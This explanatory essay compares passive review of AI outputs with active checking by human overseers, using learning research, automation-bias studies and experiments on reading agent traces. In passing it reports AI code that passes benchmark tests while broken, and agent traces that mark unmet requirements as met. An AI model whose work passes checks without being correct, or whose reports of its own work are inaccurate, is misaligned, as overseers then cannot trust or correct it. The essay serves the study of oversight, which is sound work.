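# Does actively reconstructing AI reasoning make human overseers better than passively reviewing it?

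## What counts as active or passive checking, and how to score it

Human oversight of AI means people watch what an AI system produces and step in when they judge it wrong or harmful. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which somebody has the job of monitoring and the power to intervene. They consider it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. What the overseer should do with an AI's answer is usually left open. One arrangement is to show the person the answer, perhaps with reasons, and ask for approval. Another is to require the person to produce something, such as their own answer, before approving. This takes more time and may or may not improve the checking.

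### One function, checked two ways

An example from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between active and passive checking. ChatGPT wrote a function for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests. The function must return the elements that two lists of numbers share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's version finds and sorts the shared elements, but its last line, `list(set(common_elems))`, turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list. A Python set has no order, so this conversion can undo the sorting.

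The function passes HumanEval's tests anyway. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it correctly returns [2, 3]. The *EvalPlus Poster*, which presents the same work, exposes the fault with two copies of [6, 8, 1], for which the function returns [8, 1, 6]. The first result was in order only by luck, because Python's standard interpreter places small whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by eight. This puts 2 before 3, but it also puts 8 (remainder zero) before 1 and 6.

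A passive reviewer sees the function and a note that all tests passed. They read the task description, spot the line that sorts, find the code tidy and approve it. An active checker must submit something before they can approve the function, such as a pair of input lists and the output they expect. Suppose they use [6, 8, 1] for both lists and write down [1, 6, 8] as the expected output. They then run the function and see that the order is wrong. This takes little skill but some luck, because with [1, 2, 3] they would have approved the function too.

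Newer models make the same kind of mistake on much larger tasks. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a broken requirement in 34.4% of 4,487 frontier-model submissions that had passed their benchmarks' own tests.

### What each kind of checking asks of the person

Passive review is oversight in which the person reads what the AI supplies and accepts or rejects it. The AI may supply only a verdict ("correct, all tests pass"), a verdict with an explanation, or a record of its steps, such as the commands it ran, its drafts and its test results. An explanation might say that the function finds the common elements, removes duplicates and sorts them, which accurately describes all of the code except the last line. A passive reviewer may read carefully and find the fault in the code. The review is still passive because the procedure lets someone approve without producing anything.

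Active checking requires the overseer to produce something before approving. It has four forms, and the function above looks different in each.

In answer-first checking, the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. A programmer might write the whole function or, with less work, just the output a given input should produce. If the answers differ, the person then has to explain why. The method fails when the person makes the same mistake as the AI, and on a long task, writing a complete answer can take as much work as doing the job without AI.

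Reconstruction means working out the reasoning behind an output, by completing or explaining it, instead of only reading it. For example, an interface could hide the function's last line and ask the checker to supply it. Most programmers would return the sorted list, and the mismatch with ChatGPT's line would show them where the fault is. The result depends heavily on which step the interface hides. If it hides the sorting line instead, the checker writes a line that matches ChatGPT's and becomes more confident in a broken function.

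A checker can also question the output, which means raising at least one specific doubt and following it up. For example, the checker might ask why a sorted list needs to become a set again. If the AI replies that the conversion removes duplicates, that sounds sensible and is true of sets, but it doesn't justify the step, because the duplicates had already been removed. A checker who accepts the reply without following it up has gone back to reading an explanation.

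Writing a test means choosing an input and stating the expected output, which has to come from the requirement. Someone who runs the function, sees [2, 3] and enters [2, 3] as the expected value has copied the AI's answer into the test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) calls the difficulty of determining the right outcome the test-oracle problem. Yao and colleagues use AI agents to split the task into separate requirements (here, shared, unique and sorted), mark which ones the existing tests cover, and write new tests for the gaps. A person could follow the same routine.

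A failed test is strong evidence of a defect if the expected value is right, but a passed test is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a faulty change to the web framework Django that passed an AI reviewer's test because the test covered only part of the required behaviour. Some requirements never reach the task description. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the program should raise an error when it meets an unsupported data type, according to the bug report. A separate requirement, of the kind maintainers raise in review, is that the error message name the type. A maintainer who answers before seeing the AI's version might include the name out of habit and then notice that the AI left it out, but a newcomer who derives tests from the bug report alone would have no reason to check for it.

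A design's label does not determine whether people check actively or passively. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, built a tool that divides a question into subtasks, suggests answers where the AI is confident, and leaves the rest to the person. On one set of questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people using the tool on those questions were mostly doing passive review.

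The main worry about passive review is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that this bias makes faulty outputs especially hard to detect, because the person is no longer looking for evidence of errors.

Cognitive forcing is any interface or procedure that makes a person think before accepting a recommendation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes it as making it harder to accept advice. Answer-first checking is one example. A thirty-second wait before the approve button appears is another, but it is not active checking, because the person can sit through it without producing anything.

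Scalable oversight means methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they could not judge well on their own. Many of these methods use more AI, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.

### Better today, or still good in a year

A "better overseer" could mean someone who catches more errors in today's work, or someone who can still catch errors after a year of working beside the AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper on oversight interfaces, lists over-reliance and de-skilling as separate side effects of automation, and there is good reason to keep them separate. If an interface always prompted users to test with unsorted numbers, they would catch ChatGPT's fault every time but might learn nothing they could apply without the prompt. A trainee who works out every answer unaided may catch few errors this month but many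 next year.

The two meanings need different measurements. The first requires only a count of catches while the procedure is in use. The second requires a later test on new material, because catches made during the procedure don't directly measure later performance. That test needs a comparison group that spent the same period on passive review, and preferably the prompts should be switched off. One procedure might improve both immediate and later performance, since people tend to remember material better when they produce it than when they read it (the generation effect).

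### Catch rate and false override rate

Every item an overseer handles ends in one of four ways. If the AI was wrong, the overseer either catches the error or lets it through. If the AI was right, the overseer either leaves the answer alone or spoils it. Two rates summarise these outcomes:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the overseer rejects or corrects. The remainder is overreliance, meaning acceptance of AI output that is wrong.
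- The false override rate is the share of right AI outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects or changes.

A person can reject an AI's error without correcting it. A programmer who throws out ChatGPT's faulty function and writes another broken one has caught the error, but the software is no better. Shi and colleagues use a stricter measure, the probability that the human's answer is right given that the AI's is wrong. The two measures agree when every catch leads to a correct answer, as in the example below.

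Overall accuracy, the share of items that end up right, can hide both rates. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 items. One overseer approves everything and finishes with 900 right. Another corrects 90 of the 100 errors but changes 90 right answers to wrong ones, and also finishes with 900. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Of these, 16 reported accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, but only eight reported how often people rejected correct advice, so most did not report both rates.

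Now put a passive reviewer and an active checker beside the same AI. The numbers are invented.

| | AI alone | Passive reviewer | Active checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, of 100 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Right answers spoiled, of 900 | 0 | 18 | 72 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| False override rate | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Items right at the end | 900 | 912 | 878 |

The active checker catches 20 more errors than the passive reviewer and still leaves fewer items right, fewer even than the AI alone. The reason is that right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a small false override rate does a lot of damage. Write p for the AI's accuracy, c for the share of errors corrected and f for the false override rate. Then

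final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

and the overseer improves on the AI alone only if c/f is greater than p/(1 − p). At 90% accuracy the ratio has to exceed 9. The passive reviewer manages 15 and the active checker 6.25.

This makes passive review the better procedure only if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Moving from passive to active checking catches 20 more errors but spoils 54 more answers, or 2.7 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile if a missed error is a fatal drug dose and a spoiled answer is a needless phone call to the pharmacy, but not if a missed error is a typo in an internal memo, even before counting the checker's time.

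The ranking also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the AI is right on only 600 items and both people keep the same rates. The active checker now gets 752 right and the passive reviewer gets 708. At these rates, the two procedures are equally accurate when the AI is right about 77% of the time. Real overseers' rates would probably shift as the AI changed, because a better AI may leave errors that are harder to spot. So a finding that active checking raised accuracy with a weak model is not enough to show that it would do so with a strong one.

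### Sharper, or only more suspicious?

Catches and false overrides can both rise simply because a person has become readier to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse error detection with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well someone tells wrong outputs from right ones) from response bias (how readily they report an error on given evidence). In the theory's standard version, each output arouses some degree of suspicion, and the person objects when that suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by wrong outputs and the average aroused by right ones, measured in standard deviations.

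In the invented example, that gap is about 1.5 for the passive reviewer and 1.4 for the active checker. On this reading, the active checker overrides more answers because of a lower threshold, not a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the passive reviewer lowered their threshold until they also overrode 72 right answers, they would catch about 55 errors, slightly more than the active checker. A manager could get most of that increase in caught errors by telling reviewers to be stricter. So the case for active checking is strongest when the catch rate rises and the false override rate holds steady or falls.

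To calculate either rate, someone has to know which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work often nobody does. Experimenters avoid this problem by using questions with known answers or by planting errors, but they can usually plant only a few. A checker who catches five of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 20% to 80%.

Neither rate shows why an error got through. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have deferred to the AI or may have reached the same answer independently. Researchers can distinguish these cases with answer-first designs, which record the person's own answer before showing the AI's. They can't do so with passive review, which doesn't record an initial answer.

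## Learning experiments: what producing an answer does for memory and judgement

The idea that people gain something by producing an answer instead of reading one comes from decades-old research in the psychology of learning, and the main results have held up well. Nearly all of them concern what people remember or understand afterwards, whereas an overseer has to find a fault in someone else's work, often within minutes. The experiments are therefore better evidence on whether active checking maintains people's ability to catch errors over the long term than on whether it helps them catch errors in the work they are checking.

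### Completing a word instead of reading it

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested the common belief that people learn better by doing than by taking information in. They gave psychology students at the University of Toronto a stack of cards. In one group, each card showed a word and the first letter of another, such as "rapid–f", and the student knew the rule linking the two, in this case that they were synonyms. The student had to say "rapid, fast". In the other group, each card showed both words and the student read them aloud. Both groups said the same words, so they differed only in whether students came up with the second word themselves or read it.

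The first experiment used 24 students and 100 cards, 20 for each of five rules (association, category, opposite, synonym and rhyme). Immediately afterwards, the students circled the word in each set of three that had come up on the cards. Those who had generated the words recognised more of them, and were more confident about the ones they got right. The advantage did not depend reliably on the rule, or on whether students had four seconds per card or set their own pace. Four more experiments found the same result with other designs and tests. In the last, students saw one word of a rhyming pair and tried to recall the other, over five rounds. They recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of the words they had read.

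In the recognition tests, producing a word helped students recognise only that word. A student who produced "cave" from "save" later recognised "cave" more easily but did no better on "save", despite having needed it to find the answer. The recall tests were inconclusive on this point. If oversight works the same way, hiding one line of a program and having the checker supply it will help the checker remember that line but will do little to help them remember the lines around it.

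The design also made wrong answers rare. People had a rule and a first letter to work from, and they nearly always produced the intended word. The median error rate in the first experiment was 6%, and Slamecka and Graf excluded the failed items from the scoring because they wanted to compare memory for identical words. The generation effect therefore describes what happens after someone produces the right answer, but an overseer working on a hard task may often produce the wrong one.

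In 2007 Sharon Bertsch and colleagues pooled 86 studies and found that generating material rather than reading it improved memory by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. Across 310 experiments published between 1978 and 2019, people remembered about ten percentage points more of what they generated than of what they read. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, but extrapolating to an infinitely large sample still leaves an advantage of eight points, so selective publication may explain a little of the effect but probably not much.

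Hirshman and Bjork (1988) concluded that experiments exaggerate the effect when the same people generate some items and read others, partly because participants may give the two kinds of item different amounts of attention. Across the published experiments, the advantage is about 14 points when the same people do both and seven points when separate groups generate and read. The seven-point figure is the better guide for oversight if an organisation plans to have each person use one procedure for all their work.

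The effect also varies with the material and the task. It is absent for meaningless strings of letters and large for numbers (about 21 points), which suggests that people must be able to connect what they produce to something they already know. For visual details, such as the colour or typeface of a word, reading does slightly better than generating. Making the task harder does not increase the effect. In experiments that compared hard and easy generation tasks, both gave an advantage of about 17 points. Having more freedom in what to produce does seem to help. On recall tests, people who had to come up with a word from a cue alone remembered more than people who also had a rule and the first letters. So checkers should remember more if they are asked for their own answer than if they fill in a single blank on a form, and making the blank harder to fill should not help.

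### Recalling a passage and explaining a text

Overseers mostly deal with arguments and documents, so experiments with prose passages are closer to their work. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student then reread one passage and wrote down everything they could remember of the other, without looking back at it or being told what they had missed. Psychologists call this second task retrieval practice. Depending on their group, students took a final recall test five minutes, two days or a week later.

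| Final test after | Recalled, reread passage | Recalled, passage with retrieval practice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Rereading won on the day and lost by 14 points on both later tests.

A second experiment, with 180 students, showed a sharper contrast. Some students read a passage for four five-minute periods, getting through it about 14 times. Others read it for one period, getting through it three or four times, and then took three recall tests. Five minutes later, the readers recalled 83% of the passage, compared with 71% for the tested students. After a week, the readers recalled only 40%, while the tested students recalled 61%. At the end of the learning session, Roediger and Karpicke had also asked everyone how well they expected to remember the passage in a week. The readers were more confident, with an average rating of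 4.8 out of 7, against 4.0 for the students who took three tests.

Anyone who compared the two methods that afternoon, or asked the students how well they had learned, would have picked the one that worked worse in the long run. A company that tries active checking for a day could make the same mistake.

Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) note that retrieval practice and generation look similar on the surface. Slamecka and Graf had already considered that generating a word might itself be a kind of recall, from general knowledge instead of from a list. How much a person has to retrieve probably matters for oversight. A checker who writes down how a task should go before seeing the AI's version has to recall what they know about such tasks, while one who fills a gap in the AI's text may only be following the surrounding text.

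People can remember a passage without understanding it. Research on self-explanation comes closer to measuring understanding. Self-explanation means explaining material to oneself while studying it, and drawing inferences that go beyond the text. An early study by Michelene Chi and colleagues followed eight college students learning physics from worked solutions. The four who later did best got 82% of the test problems right and had produced about 15 explanations per solution, compared with 46% and about three for the other four. This is weak evidence that explaining improves learning, because strong students may simply explain more.

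In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) gave 24 eighth-grade pupils a passage of 101 sentences on the human circulatory system. They prompted 14 pupils to explain each sentence as they went and had the other ten read the passage twice. One pupil read that the septum divides the heart in two and that each side pumps blood to a different place, and worked out that the septum keeps the blood from mixing, which the text had not stated. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the pupils who explained and by 22 among those who reread. On the harder questions, which required inferences beyond the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Pupils could look back at the text during the final test, so the difference reflects understanding more than memory.

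One of those harder questions asked why a hole in the septum would make the body distribute oxygen less efficiently. To answer it, pupils had to work out what goes wrong when a part fails, which is about as close as these learning experiments come to an overseer's job. The pupils who had explained the text did better on questions of this type.

However, the pupils who explained also spent longer on the passage, an average of two hours and five minutes against one hour and six minutes for the others. Unequal time is a problem across this literature. Over 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants, prompting people to explain improved learning by 0.55 standard deviations. The improvement was 0.72 where the explainers took longer than the comparison group and 0.41 where both took about the same time, although this difference could be due to chance. When Katherine McEldoon and colleagues gave the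 comparison pupils extra mathematics problems to fill the time, they found little difference between the groups. A fair test of reconstruction would have to give passive reviewers as much time as those reconstructing the reasoning.

A supplied explanation provides some, but not all, of the benefit of self-explanation. Self-explanation beat no extra explanation by 0.67 standard deviations and a supplied explanation by 0.35. The smaller figure is the relevant one for oversight, because an AI can supply explanations on demand.

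### Difficulties worth having

Robert Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make learning slower or harder but improve later performance. Examples include retrieval practice, spreading study over several days, and mixing different kinds of problem. Bjork distinguishes performance during practice from lasting learning. Rereading makes a passage easy to recall for the next few minutes, and people take that ease as a sign that they have learned it. Recalling something half-forgotten feels worse than rereading it but strengthens the memory more.

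Bjork argued that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the knowledge and skill to overcome it. The memory experiments above largely met this condition. Slamecka and Graf's students nearly always found the word, and Roediger and Karpicke's students recalled about 70% of the passage at their first attempt.

Novices can learn more from studying a solution than from producing one. In the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who studied worked examples, which are problems printed with their full solutions, with students who had to solve the practice problems themselves. The students with worked examples got through the material faster, and they then solved similar problems more quickly and with fewer errors. Sweller argued that novices don't yet recognise the type of problem, so they have to search for a way to solve it, and the search takes up the attention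 they would need to notice how the solution works.

The advantage of studying worked examples fades with experience. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues followed trade apprentices through their training. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, but the gap closed as they improved and eventually reversed. Kalyuga and colleagues call this the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already knows a procedure learns little from rereading its steps and more from carrying them out.

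This suggests that answer-first checking suits experienced staff and may waste a beginner's time. A junior programmer who cannot yet write a function that finds and sorts shared elements will probably learn more by reading a good one. Sweller's worked examples were correct, so students could safely learn from them, but the AI's function may be faulty. A beginner who treats ChatGPT's faulty function as a worked example learns its mistake of converting the sorted list to a set at the last step, which loses the order.

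A failed attempt can still be useful if a correction follows. Rosalind Potts and David Shanks found in 2014 that people who guessed wrongly and then saw the right answer remembered it better than people who had only read it. Teachers can supply that correction, but overseers often never find out which of their decisions were wrong, so they may practise the same mistake for months. None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so we need separate evidence on whether people who work with one keep their skills.

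### Finding a fault in someone else's work

Someone can remember material perfectly and still miss what is wrong with it. In the experiments so far, people only had to learn correct material. Chi and colleagues' pupils, for example, explained true sentences from a biology textbook. If an overseer explains a false sentence, the explanation could do harm. A checker who explains the last line of ChatGPT's function by writing that it removes duplicates may become more comfortable with it. Checkers should probably be asked instead to work out what the line does to a particular list, because their answer can then conflict with the AI's.

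Producing something can also make its faults harder to see. In 1993 Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton had students write essays and later proofread either their own essay or another student's. The students missed more errors in their own, probably because writers know which word should come next and so look less closely at the word on the page.

Some forms of active checking could recreate this problem. Suppose an AI drafts a report, leaves out two steps of the argument, and has the checker fill them in before approving the whole. The checker is then reviewing a text they partly wrote, and the AI's draft has shaped what they added. Answer-first checking is less likely to cause this problem because the person's answer and the AI's remain separate.

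People are also less critical of their own reasoning than of other people's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked people to solve short logic problems and give an argument for each answer. One problem, for example, asked what follows for certain about a shop's fruit if none of its apples are organic. The participants then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected the argument they had given earlier.

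Participants rejected their own disguised arguments more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they had become more sensitive to bad arguments, not just more hostile to other people's ideas.

That is awkward for active checking, because it suggests that people judge an argument best when they come to it as outsiders, as passive reviewers do. Someone who has just committed to an answer may judge it less strictly than the AI's. If they are wrong and the AI is right, the result is a false override.

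This evidence has limits. According to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a news report on the experiments, about half of the participants noticed the trick, and Trouche and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. The excluded people tended to have done well on the logic problems. Some of those who remained may have given little attention to the problems or to what they had written. The supposed author was also a fellow participant with no particular authority, and a reviewer who has watched an AI get 95 answers out of 100 right may be less suspicious of its next argument.

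### Discovering that one does not understand

A more promising argument for reconstruction than its effect on memory is that trying to explain something can show people they understand it less well than they thought. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from one to seven, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, for other kinds of knowledge, such as capital cities, film plots and how to carry out everyday procedures.

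Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people can see or picture the parts of a device and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. A record of an AI's steps can lead to the same mistake. Every line of ChatGPT's function is visible and every operation is familiar, so a programmer can feel that they understand it until they have to write down the order of the list after the last line, which passive review never requires. Roediger and Karpicke's readers were similarly overconfident, expecting to remember the most but remembering the least.

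Still, Rozenblit and Keil measured confidence, and lower confidence could affect an overseer in several ways. A checker who finds that they can't explain a program might study it harder and catch the fault. They might instead decide that the AI understands the program better than they do, and approve it. Or they might start doubting sound programs as well as broken ones, so that both catches and false overrides rise. Only an experiment with both right and wrong outputs can show which happens.

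### Predictions for trials of oversight

The learning experiments do not settle whether active checking works, but they do lead to predictions that trials could show to be false.

- Active checking should look better later than it does on the day. People who have practised it should catch more errors on new material weeks afterwards, with the prompts switched off, even if their catch rate was no higher than that of passive reviewers at the start. A gain that appears at once and disappears with the prompts would point to some cause other than learning.

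- If the benefit falls on what people produce, then it matters where the fault is. Checkers who supply the last line of each function should catch more faults in last lines, with little or no improvement elsewhere.

- Answer-first checking should help most when people can often reach the right answer unaided. Weak checkers may also catch many errors, because a wrong answer of their own will usually differ from the AI's, but for the same reason they will object to many of its right answers. Their false override rate should give them away.

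- Some of the advantage should go when passive reviewers get as much time as active checkers.

- People should miss more faults in an output they helped to write than in one they are seeing for the first time. If so, a colleague who took no part in the reconstruction should catch some of what the first checker missed.

- If reconstruction works by exposing gaps in understanding, confidence should fall further for faulty outputs than for sound ones. An equal fall for both would suggest that the procedure makes people more doubtful without making them better judges.

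## Experiments on reviewers who are shown verdicts, explanations or traces

People who only read an AI's output before approving it catch some of its errors. How many depends on how hard the output is to check and whether they look for errors at all. Long before language models existed, psychologists used simulated cockpits to measure how often people catch the errors of automated systems.

### Early work on automation bias

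In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect and that the gauges were always right, so they could catch any of the aid's errors by looking at the gauges.

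When the aid missed an event, students who had the aid responded 59% of the time, while students who had only the gauges responded 97% of the time. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took that action about 65% of the time. Psychologists call failing to respond to an event an omission error and taking a wrong action a commission error. Students caught only about 35% of the wrong recommendations, even though checking the gauges took little more than a glance.

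Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this literature in 2010 and attributed most of the errors to how people divide their attention. When people have several things to do, they look less often at whatever a machine is handling. Both experts and novices do this, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. Some people also looked at information that contradicted the machine and followed the machine anyway.

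In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
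|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced readers did about twice as well as the others. A hospital that tracked only routine cases would miss this benefit of experience. Even the most experienced readers were wrong on more than half of the cases with planted errors, and the study included only five such readers.

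The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional readers judged mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six is a small group, but the result suggests that an aid can distract people who do well without it.

Passive reviewers can also trust the machine too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes radiologists working with CheXpert, an AI tool that reads chest scans. They frequently overrode the tool's high-confidence predictions and frequently gave up their own better judgement for its low-confidence ones. Telling them to be more sceptical, or less, would have fixed one mistake and made the other worse, so they needed a way to tell which predictions to trust.

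### Why explanations often fail to help

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether it helps to have the AI give its reasons. Their participants did three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, because earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI was more accurate than the person. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy.

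People with AI help did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In signal-detection terms, they raised people's threshold for objecting but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The active checker in the invented example had a lower threshold instead, and objected more to everything.

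Explanations might increase overreliance because a system that has reached a wrong answer will usually produce reasons for it, so the reader sees only the case for that answer. This can't account for all the results, though, because explanations sometimes reduce overreliance.

### When an explanation is worth checking

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), argue that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the likely benefit. If so, overreliance is often a reasonable response to a badly designed explanation. Their argument is the strongest case for passive review, because it implies that a better explanation could solve the problem without the reviewer having to produce anything.

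The argument is easiest to follow with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to the reviewer, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the AI is right 90% of the time. Accepting everything earns 9 points per item on average. A perfect check would earn 10, so checking is worth at most one point of effort. Write V for the value of a right answer, p for the AI's accuracy and C for the effort of checking. A reviewer who cares only about their own reward will check when

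(1 − p)V > C

If the AI gives only a verdict, the reviewer has to solve the problem to check it, so C is the effort of solving the problem.

| Situation | Gain from checking | Effort | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, verdict only | 1 | 3 | No |
| Hard task, explanation that is hard to follow | 1 | 3 | No |
| Hard task, explanation that is easy to check | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Easy task, verdict only | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
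| Hard task, verdict only, reward five times as large | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Hard task, easy explanation, AI right 99% of the time | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |

An explanation reduces overreliance only when the task takes more effort than people will put in and the explanation takes much less effort to check. People check the AI's answer on easy tasks anyway, and when the explanation is as demanding as the task, they neither do the task nor check the explanation.

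Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suited the test because a long path is hard to find but easy to check once drawn. Showing the AI's path, rather than only naming an exit, reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard but made little difference when they were easy. Explanations that took more effort to check helped less, and paying people more for right answers reduced overreliance. The last study measured how much people valued different explanations, and its results also fitted the account.

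The same applies to ChatGPT's function from the first section, whose last line undoes the sorting. An explanation that the function returns the shared elements in order is easy to read, but the reviewer has to trace the code to check it. A display that runs the function on [6, 8, 1] and prints [8, 1, 6] beside the requirement "sorted" makes the fault obvious, so even a passive reviewer would probably catch it.

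I don't think the account makes active checking unnecessary, though. In a maze, a wrong exit cannot come with a valid path, but most work lacks this convenient property.

If a report claims to have searched every relevant source, a reader can verify the sources it cites but not whether it missed any.

Another difficulty, suggested by the last row of the table, is that checking becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. A reviewer who sensibly weighs effort against benefit will therefore stop checking, even when the explanation is good. The reviewer's reward for checking may also be much smaller than the harm an error causes. For example, a second look takes effort from a radiologist pressed for time, but the patient is the one harmed by a missed tumour. Cognitive forcing changes this calculation by requiring some effort to accept the AI's answer too.

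### Reading the record of an agent's work

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and usually leave a record of those steps, called a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use traces to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that browses the web and shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

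In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The result was wrong in one of nine finished attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting tuna recipes, and ten of twelve at working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

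The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong outputs | Accuracy on right outputs | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
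| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display was used with a different set of three tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. The participants' written explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. Rozenblit and Keil's participants made a similar mistake when they thought they knew how a device worked because they could see its parts. A flowchart probably encourages this mistake, because a plan can be sensible even when the agent carried out one of its steps badly.

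In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace, with highlights and links to the relevant screenshots, and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with each display, and half of the outputs were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

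The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs (54%) with either display, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from false overrides, which fell from two of 24 to none. When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

The effect on confidence is more worrying. On a scale from one to seven, reviewers who accepted an output with the ordinary display rated their confidence at 5.1 when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong. With the new display, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.8. A manager could therefore have learned something by asking reviewers how sure they were with the ordinary display, but almost nothing with the new one.

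A possible reason, on the cost-benefit account, is that the new display made it easier to read what the agent said it had done, but did much less to make it easier to check whether that was true. Where the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete. This is a new form of the omission error from the 1999 experiment, because reviewers look at what the machine shows them.

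Twelve people are too few to show that the display had no effect on accuracy, and the estimate is compatible with a large improvement or a moderate decline. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which is closer to active checking than to passive review. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday work, so 54% may be too high an estimate for people who only read the trace.

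On longer tasks, people have to decide how much to delegate to an AI as well as how closely to read its output. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a company's hiring test for data scientists. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they completed less of the test, so counting completed work alone would have ranked the more careful participants lower. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have both delegated more and made more mistakes.

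### Losing the option of "I don't know"

An overseer who cannot tell whether an answer is right should be able to say so and pass it to someone else. To do that, they must notice that they cannot tell, and seeing an AI's answer seems to make this harder.

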